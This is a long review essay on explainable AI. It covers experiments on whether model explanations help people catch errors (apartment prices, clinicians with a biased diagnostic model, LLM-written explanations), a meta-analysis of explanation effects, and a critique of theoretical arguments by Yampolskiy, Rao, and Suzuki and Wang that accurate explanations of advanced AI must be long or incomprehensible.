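*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested separately whether people could predict a model's output and whether they could catch its errors, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up weighted features. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Only some people in each group could see the weights. The two models gave the same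 rounded prices for all the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented them.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of a two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people shown an eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though participants would, on average, have been more accurate if they had adopted the model's prediction.

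The last two apartments tested whether people would correct the model when it was wrong. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. People without a model came closest to its sale price, and people who could see the weights were furthest from it. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same pattern.

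Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They also thought that predicting the model's high price might have made it seem normal. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the visible weights did no harm. In the fourth, participants didn't have to predict the model's price, but the harm returned, which suggests that distraction was enough to cause it. A message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms almost removed the difference.

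The researchers had designed the traps by reading the model's weights, so seeing the weights helped people who were looking for a fault and had time to think, but it hindered people who were pricing one apartment after another. The participants were laypeople doing a short online task with one simple kind of model, so the results may not apply to professionals.

### Clinicians and a biased model

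Clinicians can also miss a model's faults, even though they know far more about diagnosis than most people know about New York apartments. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. According to Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research*, each clinician saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also got heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

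Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding heatmaps did not reverse the loss. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Such a heatmap accurately shows that the model is using the wrong evidence, so a clinician who understood it would have had good reason to ignore the prediction.

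*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting or following incorrect recommendations from AI. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) traces it partly to the illusion of explanatory depth, since people who believe they understand a system may trust it too much. The illusion can also lead them to dismiss good advice. Martens and colleagues add that a doctor may accept flawed advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even though the model works differently.

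Heatmaps may be too crude to prevent this because, as Rudin argued, they do not show how a model used its evidence. The *JAMA* study also used written cases, so a clinical trial would be needed to show what would happen to patients. But it did test both good and bad advice, which some studies don't. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit from explanations, but the AI's diagnostic advice was correct in every case, so the study could not detect over-reliance.

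### Do explanations improve decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, separate groups of people received different kinds of help with decisions that had right and wrong answers. Haag measured the differences between groups in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual scores vary within a group.

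| Comparison | Average difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

People with explained AI did much better than people with no help, but that gain includes the benefit of the AI's prediction. The second row shows what the explanation alone adds, which is little. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure), an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions in every 100, and 0.09 would mean nine more in every 1,000. A single doctor or loan officer would hardly notice the smaller gain, but a bank that reviews a million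 applications might welcome 9,000 more correct decisions if the explanations cost little to produce and took little time to read.

Even 0.09 may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger benefits. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment had begun. He judged the risk of bias to be low in 17 studies, moderate in 12 and high in four. The average benefit was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, and leaving out only the high-risk studies reduced the overall average to 0.07. Neither figure is statistically significant. The low-risk studies do not rule out a small benefit, but they make a large average benefit unlikely.

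Haag also compared types of explanation. Feature attributions, such as those from SHAP, averaged 0.11, similar examples 0.07, and counterfactuals −0.02. These differences were not significant, so the results do not support choosing one type over another for every task.

These figures measure people's decisions rather than their understanding. Haag excluded studies that asked people to predict what the model would do and studies that gave explanations only after the task. An explanation could teach people much about a model without improving their decisions, for instance if they already accepted its good advice and the explanation did not reveal which advice was bad. Most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the averages are weak evidence about readable models.

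Studies of clinicians have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the 51 studies it reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with both the predictions and highlighted images. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the highlighting, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated highlighted images as understandable and trustworthy, but the study was a survey and did not test whether the images improved clinicians' work.

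### Explanations written by language models

A language model can argue fluently for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. Participants found the model's written reasoning helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer in only 56.5% of responses, the lowest figure for any kind. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated independently after the model answered, which could not report how it had reached its answer. People became worse at spotting wrong answers as explanations became better at convincing them that an answer was right.

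Explanations can persuade people even when they aren't written in fluent prose. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes studies in which explanations that used rules or examples often made people rely more on predictions, even incorrect ones.

Greater reliance on an AI does not necessarily make people less accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations appeared to make people follow the AI more often, but their average accuracy did not improve. Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones or none. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

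Simple arithmetic shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of its correct answers that people accept, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that people manage to correct. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

In a hypothetical case, an AI is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, people accept 85% of its correct answers and correct 50% of its wrong ones, so they reach the right answer 78% of the time (0.68 + 0.10). With persuasive explanations, they accept 90% of its correct answers but correct only 30% of its wrong ones, so they are still right 78% of the time (0.72 + 0.06). The explanations make people agree with the AI more often, and the gain from accepting more good advice exactly offsets the loss from accepting more bad advice.

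An explanation works better if it helps people tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an example using questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The model alone was right 60% of the time. With explanations from a language model, people accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, for an overall accuracy of 72.5% (0.60 × 0.892 + 0.40 × 0.475). People who saw only the model's predictions scored 48.5%, and those who saw explanations from experts scored 55.5%. Only the group given the language model's explanations did better than the model alone.

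The LSAT may suit written explanations unusually well because each question contains most of what a reader needs to check the answer. People can test each step of an argument against the text, whereas a loan officer can't check in that way whether an applicant will repay. Even on the LSAT, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

### How much of the problem is poor design?

Weak results might come from explanations that don't fit the task rather than from limits in the people who read them. Haag interprets his findings through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform best when information comes in a form that suits their task. A chart of weighted features may help someone classifying scans quickly, while someone trying to learn how a system behaves may gain more from "what if" cases.

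Two studies suggest that the effect of counterfactual explanations depends on the setting. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts reported better understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactuals than with LIME or another method. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who saw counterfactuals while judging loan applications reported understanding the AI's information less well than those who saw no explanation. Both findings are about how well people felt they understood, so they do not establish which explanations improved comprehension.

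*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) also measured comprehension, comparing ordinary counterfactuals, which give a single value, with versions that give a range. People who saw ranges understood the model significantly better than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw single values did not. This supports Günther and colleagues' advice to state the range within which a counterfactual holds, although the study did not test their explanation cards. But the type of explanation made no significant difference when participants had to mimic the AI's decisions, so people who saw ranges were not clearly better at predicting them.

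The apartment experiments are some of the best evidence that design matters. Adding a short warning almost eliminated the harmful effect of showing people the model's weights, even though the model and the weights stayed the same. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases and trigger such warnings. They also suggest asking people for their own judgment first, and hiding a model's weights until someone wants to see them. But a detector of unusual cases would miss errors about ordinary ones. It could flag an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but there would be no reason for it to flag an 80-year-old with respiratory failure, who is an ordinary patient, so the biased model in the *JAMA* study would still have misled clinicians about such patients.

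Another proposal is to give people more than one explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* recommends first listing what an explanation leaves unspecified, then adding a second one that covers it. For instance, if the loan officer saw SHAP's shares together with the score of a low-income applicant who had just as many applications, he would no longer conclude that income doesn't matter. Letting people explore a model themselves also gives them more information, but the paper warns that they may still not understand what they need to.

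Haag's data limit how much a mismatch between explanations and tasks can account for. If explanations helped greatly with some tasks and did harm with others, the results should vary widely. They did vary, but removing five unusual results cut the share of the variation that chance could not explain from 50% to 15%. The average barely changed, from 0.09 to 0.10. Most of the remaining comparisons are consistent with a similar small benefit. Nearly all the studies may still have used explanations that were equally ill-suited to their tasks, which the meta-analysis could not detect.

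Poor design and human limits can also be parts of the same problem, since a crowded display does harm only because people can't attend to many things at once. In the first two apartment experiments, people who could see all eight weights predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including those who saw no weights. A better display might have helped them, but for a model as large as Upstart's, designers would have to choose which few features to show a borrower or loan officer.

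## Can an accurate explanation be simple?

An explanation that shows a loan officer only five of the 2,500 features in Upstart's model is incomplete. Yampolskiy argues that some AI decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible, because any explanation short enough to understand must leave out something that mattered. He calls this unexplainability.

### The argument from compression

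Yampolskiy gives the example of a mortgage lender whose neural network considers 100 facts about an applicant and answers yes or no. If the lender sent the applicant all 100 facts and every weight in the network, the explanation would be accurate but of little use. The lender might instead name the one or two facts that counted most. Yampolskiy considers that inaccurate, because the others also contributed, and a network that considered only the top facts might have decided differently.

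The general argument has four premises:

1. A decision depends on the whole model, together with the facts of the case.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than a printout of the whole model.
3. It must still keep everything relevant to the decision.
4. No method can compress everything without losing information.

Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and simple enough to use.

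The premise about compression rests on counting. A computer stores a model and the facts of a case as a string of bits, and there are 2^N different strings of N bits. The number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

which is one too few for every string to have a shorter code of its own. For N = 3, there are eight strings but only seven shorter ones. At least two of the eight would have to share a code, and nobody could tell from that code which of them it stood for. Most strings hardly compress at all: any given method can shorten fewer than one in 500 of them by ten bits or more.

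An AI could try to avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy rejects this because the AI would sometimes pass over the best decision, and doing so could be unsafe.

### Trained models are not random strings

The counting proof shows that some strings cannot be compressed, but not that trained models are among them. The evidence suggests that trained models can usually be compressed.

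Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, shrank language models by about 30% without changing a single bit of their output. One model went from 812 gigabytes to 551. Each weight in these models takes up 16 bits, eight of which record its rough size, but only about 40 of the 256 possible sizes occur, so the common ones can have short codes. A random 812-gigabyte file would have less than a one in 2 to the power of two trillion chance of shrinking that much. *ZipServ* (2026) puts the theoretical limit for this kind of reduction at about a third.

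The smaller file is no easier for a person to read, so this result counts against Yampolskiy's use of the counting proof but doesn't bring anyone closer to an explanation. Credit models can shrink in a more helpful way. In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) started with models in which up to 1,000 small decision trees vote on each case. They removed trees and changed the voting weights of the rest, then had a program search for any input on which the old and new models disagreed. On credit data from FICO, 18 trees gave the same yes-or-no answer as the original 1,000 for every possible applicant. On COMPAS data, 13 trees were enough, and the average across 11 datasets was 79.

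An exact copy in a more readable form can also be much larger than the original. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) converted groups of ten small trees into the smallest single tree that made identical decisions. For the FICO data, the number of endpoints fell from 47 across the ten trees to 39 in the single tree, but for breast cancer data it rose from 61 to 890. Yampolskiy similarly writes that engineers could convert any neural network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

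*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) also gives a more general reason to expect trained networks to be simpler than random strings. The researchers studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. Such inputs can occur in 128 combinations, so about 3 × 10^38 functions are possible, and nearly all of them are complex. But when the researchers set a network's weights at random, simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Even in a network with a relatively weak bias toward simplicity, they estimated the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average one.

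This preference helps networks learn. After training on half of the 128 combinations, a network with a strong preference for simplicity predicted the other half well if the true pattern was simple, and badly if it was very complex. These networks were tiny, and a network that has learned a complicated pattern from a lot of data may itself have to be complicated. But the result undermines the inference from "some strings don't compress" to "some trained models don't compress", because training does not produce random strings.

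### Explaining one decision

A decision need not depend on every fact that enters the calculation, although the mortgage example assumes it does. Suppose the network's score were a plain sum and the lender required 50 points. If the two main facts give an applicant 10 points and the other 98 could add at most 30, the lender will refuse her whatever those 98 are. An explanation of her refusal that names the two facts and states this limit is completely accurate. If the other 98 could add 60 points, Yampolskiy would be right that the two facts alone do not determine the decision. Whether an accurate explanation can be simple may therefore vary between applicants, even with the same model.

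A single decision can be much simpler than the model that makes it, as the breast cancer data show. Vidal and colleagues looked for the exact tree with the fewest levels rather than the fewest endpoints. It had 2,279 endpoints on average, but it classified any patient with at most about 13 yes-or-no questions. Nobody would want to read the whole tree, but a doctor could read one patient's path through it in a minute, and that path would include everything the tree used to classify her.

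A useful explanation also probably does not always have to be simpler than the model. SCHUFA's points table is a complete model, and people can read it as it stands. Teachers' explanations of a short formula are often much longer than the formula, because worked examples help. Yampolskiy's premise is more plausible for networks with billions of weights, where nobody could use an explanation as long as the model.

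The requirement to keep everything relevant to the decision is the most ambiguous part of the argument, because relevance depends on the question. Someone who asks why a lender refused her rather than approving her wants to know what made the difference. A counterfactual explanation can answer that accurately in one sentence, even if it reveals little about other cases.

*Impossibility theorems in AI*, a short list of such results, includes a warning from the researcher Lipton. When someone proves that no method of a certain kind can solve a problem, he recommends looking carefully at other kinds, because people who write such proofs are often careless about whether they cover every approach. Yampolskiy's proof covers attempts to reproduce the model and the data in less space, and a counterfactual explanation is not such an attempt.

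Yampolskiy limits his claim to "certain decisions" of superintelligent systems that act in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that people can fully explain and understand narrow systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he expects a range of cases in between. A mortgage network that reads 100 facts and answers yes or no is much closer to the narrow end, so the example illustrates his reasoning but falls outside his claim. For the same reason, success in compressing credit models is weak evidence about superintelligence.

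He also supports his claim by comparing networks to people. In experiments, patients who had undergone surgery to separate the two halves of their brain often made up reasons for what they had just done. This suggests that a complex system may describe its own workings inaccurately, but it leaves open whether an outside investigator could find an accurate explanation.

### Rao's complexity gap

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a more precise version of the argument. Yampolskiy counts the strings that could encode a model and its data, but two different files can make identical decisions, as the 1,000 trees and the 18 did. Rao instead measures the complexity of the function the model computes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *g*, written K(*g*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *g*'s output for every input. A model that refuses everyone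 has a very low K, even if it is stored as a network with a billion weights. Switching to another programming language changes K by no more than a fixed amount.

For Rao, an explanation of a model *f* is a simpler function *g* that approximates it. If people can cope with programs of up to *k* bits, the explanation error is the smallest error that any such program can achieve:

ε(*k*) = the smallest E(*f*, *g*) over all *g* with K(*g*) ≤ *k*

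Here E can be the average error over the cases the model is likely to meet, or the largest error on any input.

The complexity gap theorem states that if K(*g*) is smaller than K(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, and *f* would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

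Unlike the counting proof, this theorem applies to every model. But it compares an explanation with the shortest possible program for the model, which may be far shorter than the file that stores the model. An explanation of 18 trees is much smaller than a stored model of 1,000 trees, and in the FICO case it makes no errors. To know that a short explanation must be wrong somewhere, one would first have to show that no equally short program computes the same outputs as the model.

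### How wrong must a simpler explanation be?

The theorem guarantees only that the explanation fails on at least one input. An explanation of Upstart's model could be wrong only about one combination of facts that no real person will ever have.

Vidal and colleagues give a practical example of errors that hardly matter. Their exact trees had many branches that no case in the training data ever reached, some of them for impossible people, such as pregnant men. When the researchers cut these branches, the tree for the FICO data shrank from about 71 endpoints to 16, and its accuracy on new cases stayed at 69.7%. The tree for the breast cancer data shrank from 2,279 endpoints to 36, and its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%. The smaller trees no longer matched the original models everywhere, but most of the mismatches evidently affected few real cases. An unusual applicant could still need one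 of the missing branches, and equal accuracy does not prove that every decision stayed the same.

Some functions can't be explained briefly without large errors. Rao claims that if a function assigns yes or no at random to every input, any explanation slightly shorter than the full list of answers must be wrong about at least a quarter of them. This claim is too strong, because the calculation works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the list. According to standard results in information theory, an explanation half as long as the list could have an error rate of about 11%. Even so, a one-page explanation would do little better than guessing. A lender has no reason to want such a model, because random answers would not predict who repays.

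Rao also studies how the length of an explanation grows with the number of inputs. Take a model whose output can change only gradually, and divide the range of each input into ten parts. Two inputs give 100 boxes, and an explanation can list one typical output for each box. Twelve inputs give a trillion boxes. In general, with *d* inputs, a maximum slope *L* and a tolerated error δ, a program of roughly

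(*L*/δ)^*d* × log(*L*/δ)

bits is long enough. Rao calls this exponential growth the reason why models with many inputs are so hard to explain.

But the formula gives a length that is always sufficient, and many models need far less. SCHUFA's score has twelve criteria, so by the formula its explanation would have a trillion entries. Its actual table is short because the points for each criterion are added together. Rao also claims to prove that explanations of gradually changing functions always need to grow this way, but the proof can't be right as stated, since a model that gives everyone the same score has a very short and perfect explanation. The most irregular functions of this type do need explanations that grow this way, so the length needed depends on how irregular the model is, which you can't tell from the number of inputs.

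Real data make the problem easier too. Facts about a person are related to each other, so real cases cover a small part of the space of possible ones. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 features lie close to a surface with ten dimensions. If the explanation only has to be accurate on average for cases like these, the exponent in the formula is 10 instead of 1,000.

### Explanations that hold only nearby

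An explanation can also be simpler if it covers only cases similar to the applicant's. Rao defines the local explanation error as the smallest error that a program of up to *k* bits can achieve within a chosen neighbourhood of one case. This error can't exceed the worst-case error for the whole model, because an explanation of the whole model also covers the neighbourhood.

A single number can be an accurate explanation if it covers only cases similar enough to the one being explained. Suppose a lender requires 35 points, an applicant scores 20, and her score changes by at most 2 points for each £1,000 of income. Then "about 20 points" is accurate to within 10 points for anyone otherwise like her whose income is up to £5,000 higher or lower. The number alone only repeats her score, but if she also knows the income range and the limit on the error, she can conclude that a £5,000 pay rise would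 not get her the loan, since her score would be at most 30.

Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's size, so even large neighbourhoods have very short explanations. The proof divides a large neighbourhood into small ones and uses a program to look up the right number for each, but it leaves out the bits needed to store those numbers. For an irregular model, the list of numbers would grow quickly, just as it does for the whole model. So local explanations are simple because they cover few cases.

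### The regulatory trilemma

Rao uses the complexity gap to derive a trilemma for regulators. No set of rules can allow unlimited AI capabilities, require explanations that people can understand, and keep the error in those explanations negligible. Regulators can restrict how complex models may be, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The trilemma depends on what "negligible" means. Rao's proof uses the largest error on any input. With yes-or-no decisions, one wrong answer is the largest error possible, so an explanation that fails for a single imaginary applicant is as bad as one that fails for everybody. If regulators cared about average error among real applicants instead, the proof would not rule out having all three, though some models might still be too irregular to explain well.

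Rao suggests that the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, since it expects high-risk systems to be accurate and also transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But a user can interpret an output without being able to predict the system's output for every input. Rao more convincingly advises regulators to state, for each purpose, how complex an explanation may be and how much error they will accept, with less error allowed where the risks are higher. A lender would then have to measure how often its explanations are wrong instead of simply calling them faithful.

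Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result that also covers systems whose answers vary at random, such as language models. They show that four things cannot all hold: a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. By complete faithfulness they mean that a program could calculate the probability of each of the AI's possible outputs from the explanation. For a prompt *x* and a good answer *y*, and leaving out small correction terms,

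−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + *b* × (characters in the explanation) ≥ C(*y*|*x*)

Q is the probability that the AI gives that answer, *b* is the number of bits per character, and C is the length of the shortest program that turns the prompt into the answer. If the AI performs well, Q is relatively high and the first term is small. The explanation then has to make up most of that program's length.

This applies even to an explanation of how the AI responds to a single prompt, but it does not rule out short local explanations when the answer is short. A program can always contain the answer word for word, so C is never much greater than the answer's length. A loan decision is a single bit, so the inequality sets almost no minimum length for its explanation. For a one-page reply from a language model, the minimum is at most about a page. For a detailed image or a whole book, it could be very long. A completely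 faithful explanation of a one-page reply may well have to be much longer than a page, but this theorem does not prove it.

Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate C in practice for complex tasks. They believe language is complex enough for the limit to matter, partly because programs could not write good text until very large models arrived.

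### Program length and human understanding

All these results measure simplicity by length, which is a poor guide to how hard something is for people to understand. Yampolskiy quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, who wrote in 1998 that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information "but not the complexity to understand them".

Short programs can be impossible to follow. A lender could scramble each application with a standard encryption method and approve it if the last digit of the result were even. The program would fit on a page, but no applicant could predict its answer without running it. If the lender instead set a different minimum income for each of 10,000 postcodes, with no pattern, even the shortest program would be long because it would have to contain the whole list. But any rejected applicant could look up her postcode and see why the lender had refused her.

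Suzuki and Wang defend a limit on length as a minimum condition for explanations. People can read and remember only so much, so an explanation that is too long will fail whatever it contains. If a long explanation is understandable because it follows a regular pattern, a shorter one could describe the pattern instead. This argument is reasonable for someone who has to understand the entire model, but it does not apply to the applicant with the postcode list, who needs only one line of it.

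Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, and no general method can calculate it. Rao suggests estimating it from the size of a model, such as the number of nodes in a decision tree. This estimate can be far too high, as the reduction from 1,000 trees to 18 showed. A regulator who relied on such estimates might excuse a lender from explaining a model that only looked complicated.

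Rao leaves to future work both measures that better match human thinking and a treatment of causal and counterfactual explanations. Any such measure would have to account for what the reader already knows. For instance, one sentence can explain the pneumonia model's asthma rule to a doctor, but nobody could have found that sentence by compressing the model.

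## Can people follow an explanation from a more capable machine?

The sentence that explains the asthma rule to a doctor would mean little to a four-year-old. Yampolskiy argues that a sufficiently capable AI would put every adult in the child's position. He calls this incomprehensibility, meaning that for some of the AI's decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. His argument about compression concerned what an explanation loses when someone shortens it. This argument applies even when the explanation is as long as it needs to be, because the limit is the reader's ability to understand it.

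### Proofs and the ability to understand them

Yampolskiy argues that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was right. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be too long or too hard for anyone to follow, so explanations can be too. He adds that understanding requires a minimum level of ability, which is why universities ask for test scores. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, prospective mathematical sciences students average 163 and prospective history students average 148. A system far more capable than people would then make some decisions whose proofs even the cleverest person couldn't understand.

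Treating an explanation as a proof works better for chess than for lending, because the rules of chess determine which moves win. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid, and whether to accept a 10% risk of default is a policy choice, so no proof can show that the refusal was right. A proof that a decision was right also doesn't show how the system reached it. A chess program might sacrifice its queen because similar sacrifices had worked before, and calculate the checkmate only when someone asked for an explanation. The calculation would prove that the move was right, but it wouldn't be the reason the program chose it.

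The claim about length is correct. If a formula could give a maximum length for the shortest proof of any provable statement, a computer could find out whether a statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements of arithmetic, so no such formula exists, and some fairly short statements have only enormously long proofs. This doesn't show that any decision people care about depends on such a proof.

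The claim about ability is harder to test. The admission scores only show who applies for which course, and a historian might follow a mathematical explanation if she had more time. Yampolskiy also suggests that some concepts might require an IQ of 250, higher than anyone has ever scored. But IQ only ranks people against each other. On the usual scale, about one person in 10^23 would score 250 or higher, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived, so nobody can say what such a person would understand.

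Memory is a more convincing limit. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, and a machine might hold a trillion. But people also write things down, use computers, study for years and divide up work too big for one person. Yampolskiy asks whether any single human could understand an explanation completely. By that standard, perhaps nobody understands a modern airliner, although the people who build it collectively understand all its parts.

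### Children, automata and Gödel's theorem

Yampolskiy compares people listening to a superintelligence with children listening to adults. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may hear about a seed from the father and an egg from the mother, and a younger child may hear about a stork. Yampolskiy expects that a superintelligence would also have to give us either a simplified explanation or a false one. A child can build on the simplified answer later but will have to discard the story about the stork. So a more capable speaker doesn't have to lie, and teaching can narrow the gap in ability. But a child's brain grows into an adult's, and no amount of teaching will get a cat to understand where kittens come from. We can't tell from the comparison whether we would be more like the child or the cat.

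His second comparison comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is a machine whose only memory is a fixed number of internal states. No such machine can recognise exactly those strings that consist of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. A machine with ten states, for example, must end up in the same state after two different counts of *a*'s, say three and seven. It then responds identically to whatever follows, so if it accepts seven *a*'s followed by seven *b*'s, it also wrongly accepts three *a*'s followed by seven *b*'s. Machines with more memory can recognise these strings, and Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligence would similarly surpass people.

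A person with a pencil can count the letters, though, and with enough paper and time can do any calculation that a computer can. Yampolskiy accepts that real machines have finite memory and that people would belong to the same class as a superintelligence if they had infinite time. He claims that people would fail in practice, which may well be true, but the theorems about automata don't establish it. In earlier work he argued that a human mind can't fully understand a mind with many more states, because its own number of states is finite. But a large number of states doesn't by itself make a system hard to understand. A child who has seen how the wheels of an odometer carry over can understand one with a hundred wheels, which has 10^100 possible readings.

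Every decision a computer makes has a finite trace, the list of steps that led to it, so people always have something to follow. For a network with a billion weights, the trace of one output contains about two billion multiplications and additions. A person who did one every second without sleeping would finish in 63 years. She would have confirmed the output but might still not know why those weights produce it.

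The third comparison uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer could check, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy maps decisions to statements about numbers and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping might not preserve the meaning of the decision, which greatly weakens the argument. If "refuse this loan" turns into an unrelated statement about numbers, the lack of a proof is no evidence that the refusal lacks an explanation.

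A mapping that preserved the meaning would lead to the opposite conclusion. The statement "This program, given this application, outputs a refusal" can be written in arithmetic, and whenever it is true, the trace proves it. Gödel's unprovable statements typically claim that no number has a certain property, and no finite calculation can check every number. His theorem also limits machines as much as people, because if a statement has no proof from certain axioms, even a superintelligence cannot prove it from them.

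### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test, because programs have long played it better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

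The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers used a computer to search for a direction that separated the continuation AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected at every step, using as few of the internal numbers as possible.

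This produced many candidate concepts, but some were familiar ideas and others were useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts that another program could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than one in 50 of the original candidates.

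Three of the grandmasters had ratings between 2700 and 2800, and one was rated just below 2700. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's choice. The table gives the published percentages, and the counts are calculated from the number of puzzles each player saw.

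| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The first player accounts for five of the 11 extra answers, and the fourth improved by a single puzzle. With so few puzzles, an easier final set could explain part of the gain. Schut and colleagues also don't describe a comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so the players may have benefited from the practice itself or got used to the program's style.

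The players' comments are better evidence that they learned something specific. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the black king's position enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. When shown this, the grandmaster called the idea "clever" and explained which of Black's plans it spoiled. This player had missed all four of the concept's puzzles at first, and later solved two of four new ones. The teaching failed with another concept, where a player found AlphaZero's move in a first-round puzzle but missed it in a last-round puzzle.

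The experiment suggests that a machine can use chess concepts that the best players don't know, and that those players can learn some of them. It can't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers selected ones that were easy to teach. Their standard was also less demanding than Yampolskiy's. The players only had to choose better moves after seeing examples, and nobody had to put a concept into words or understand AlphaZero completely.

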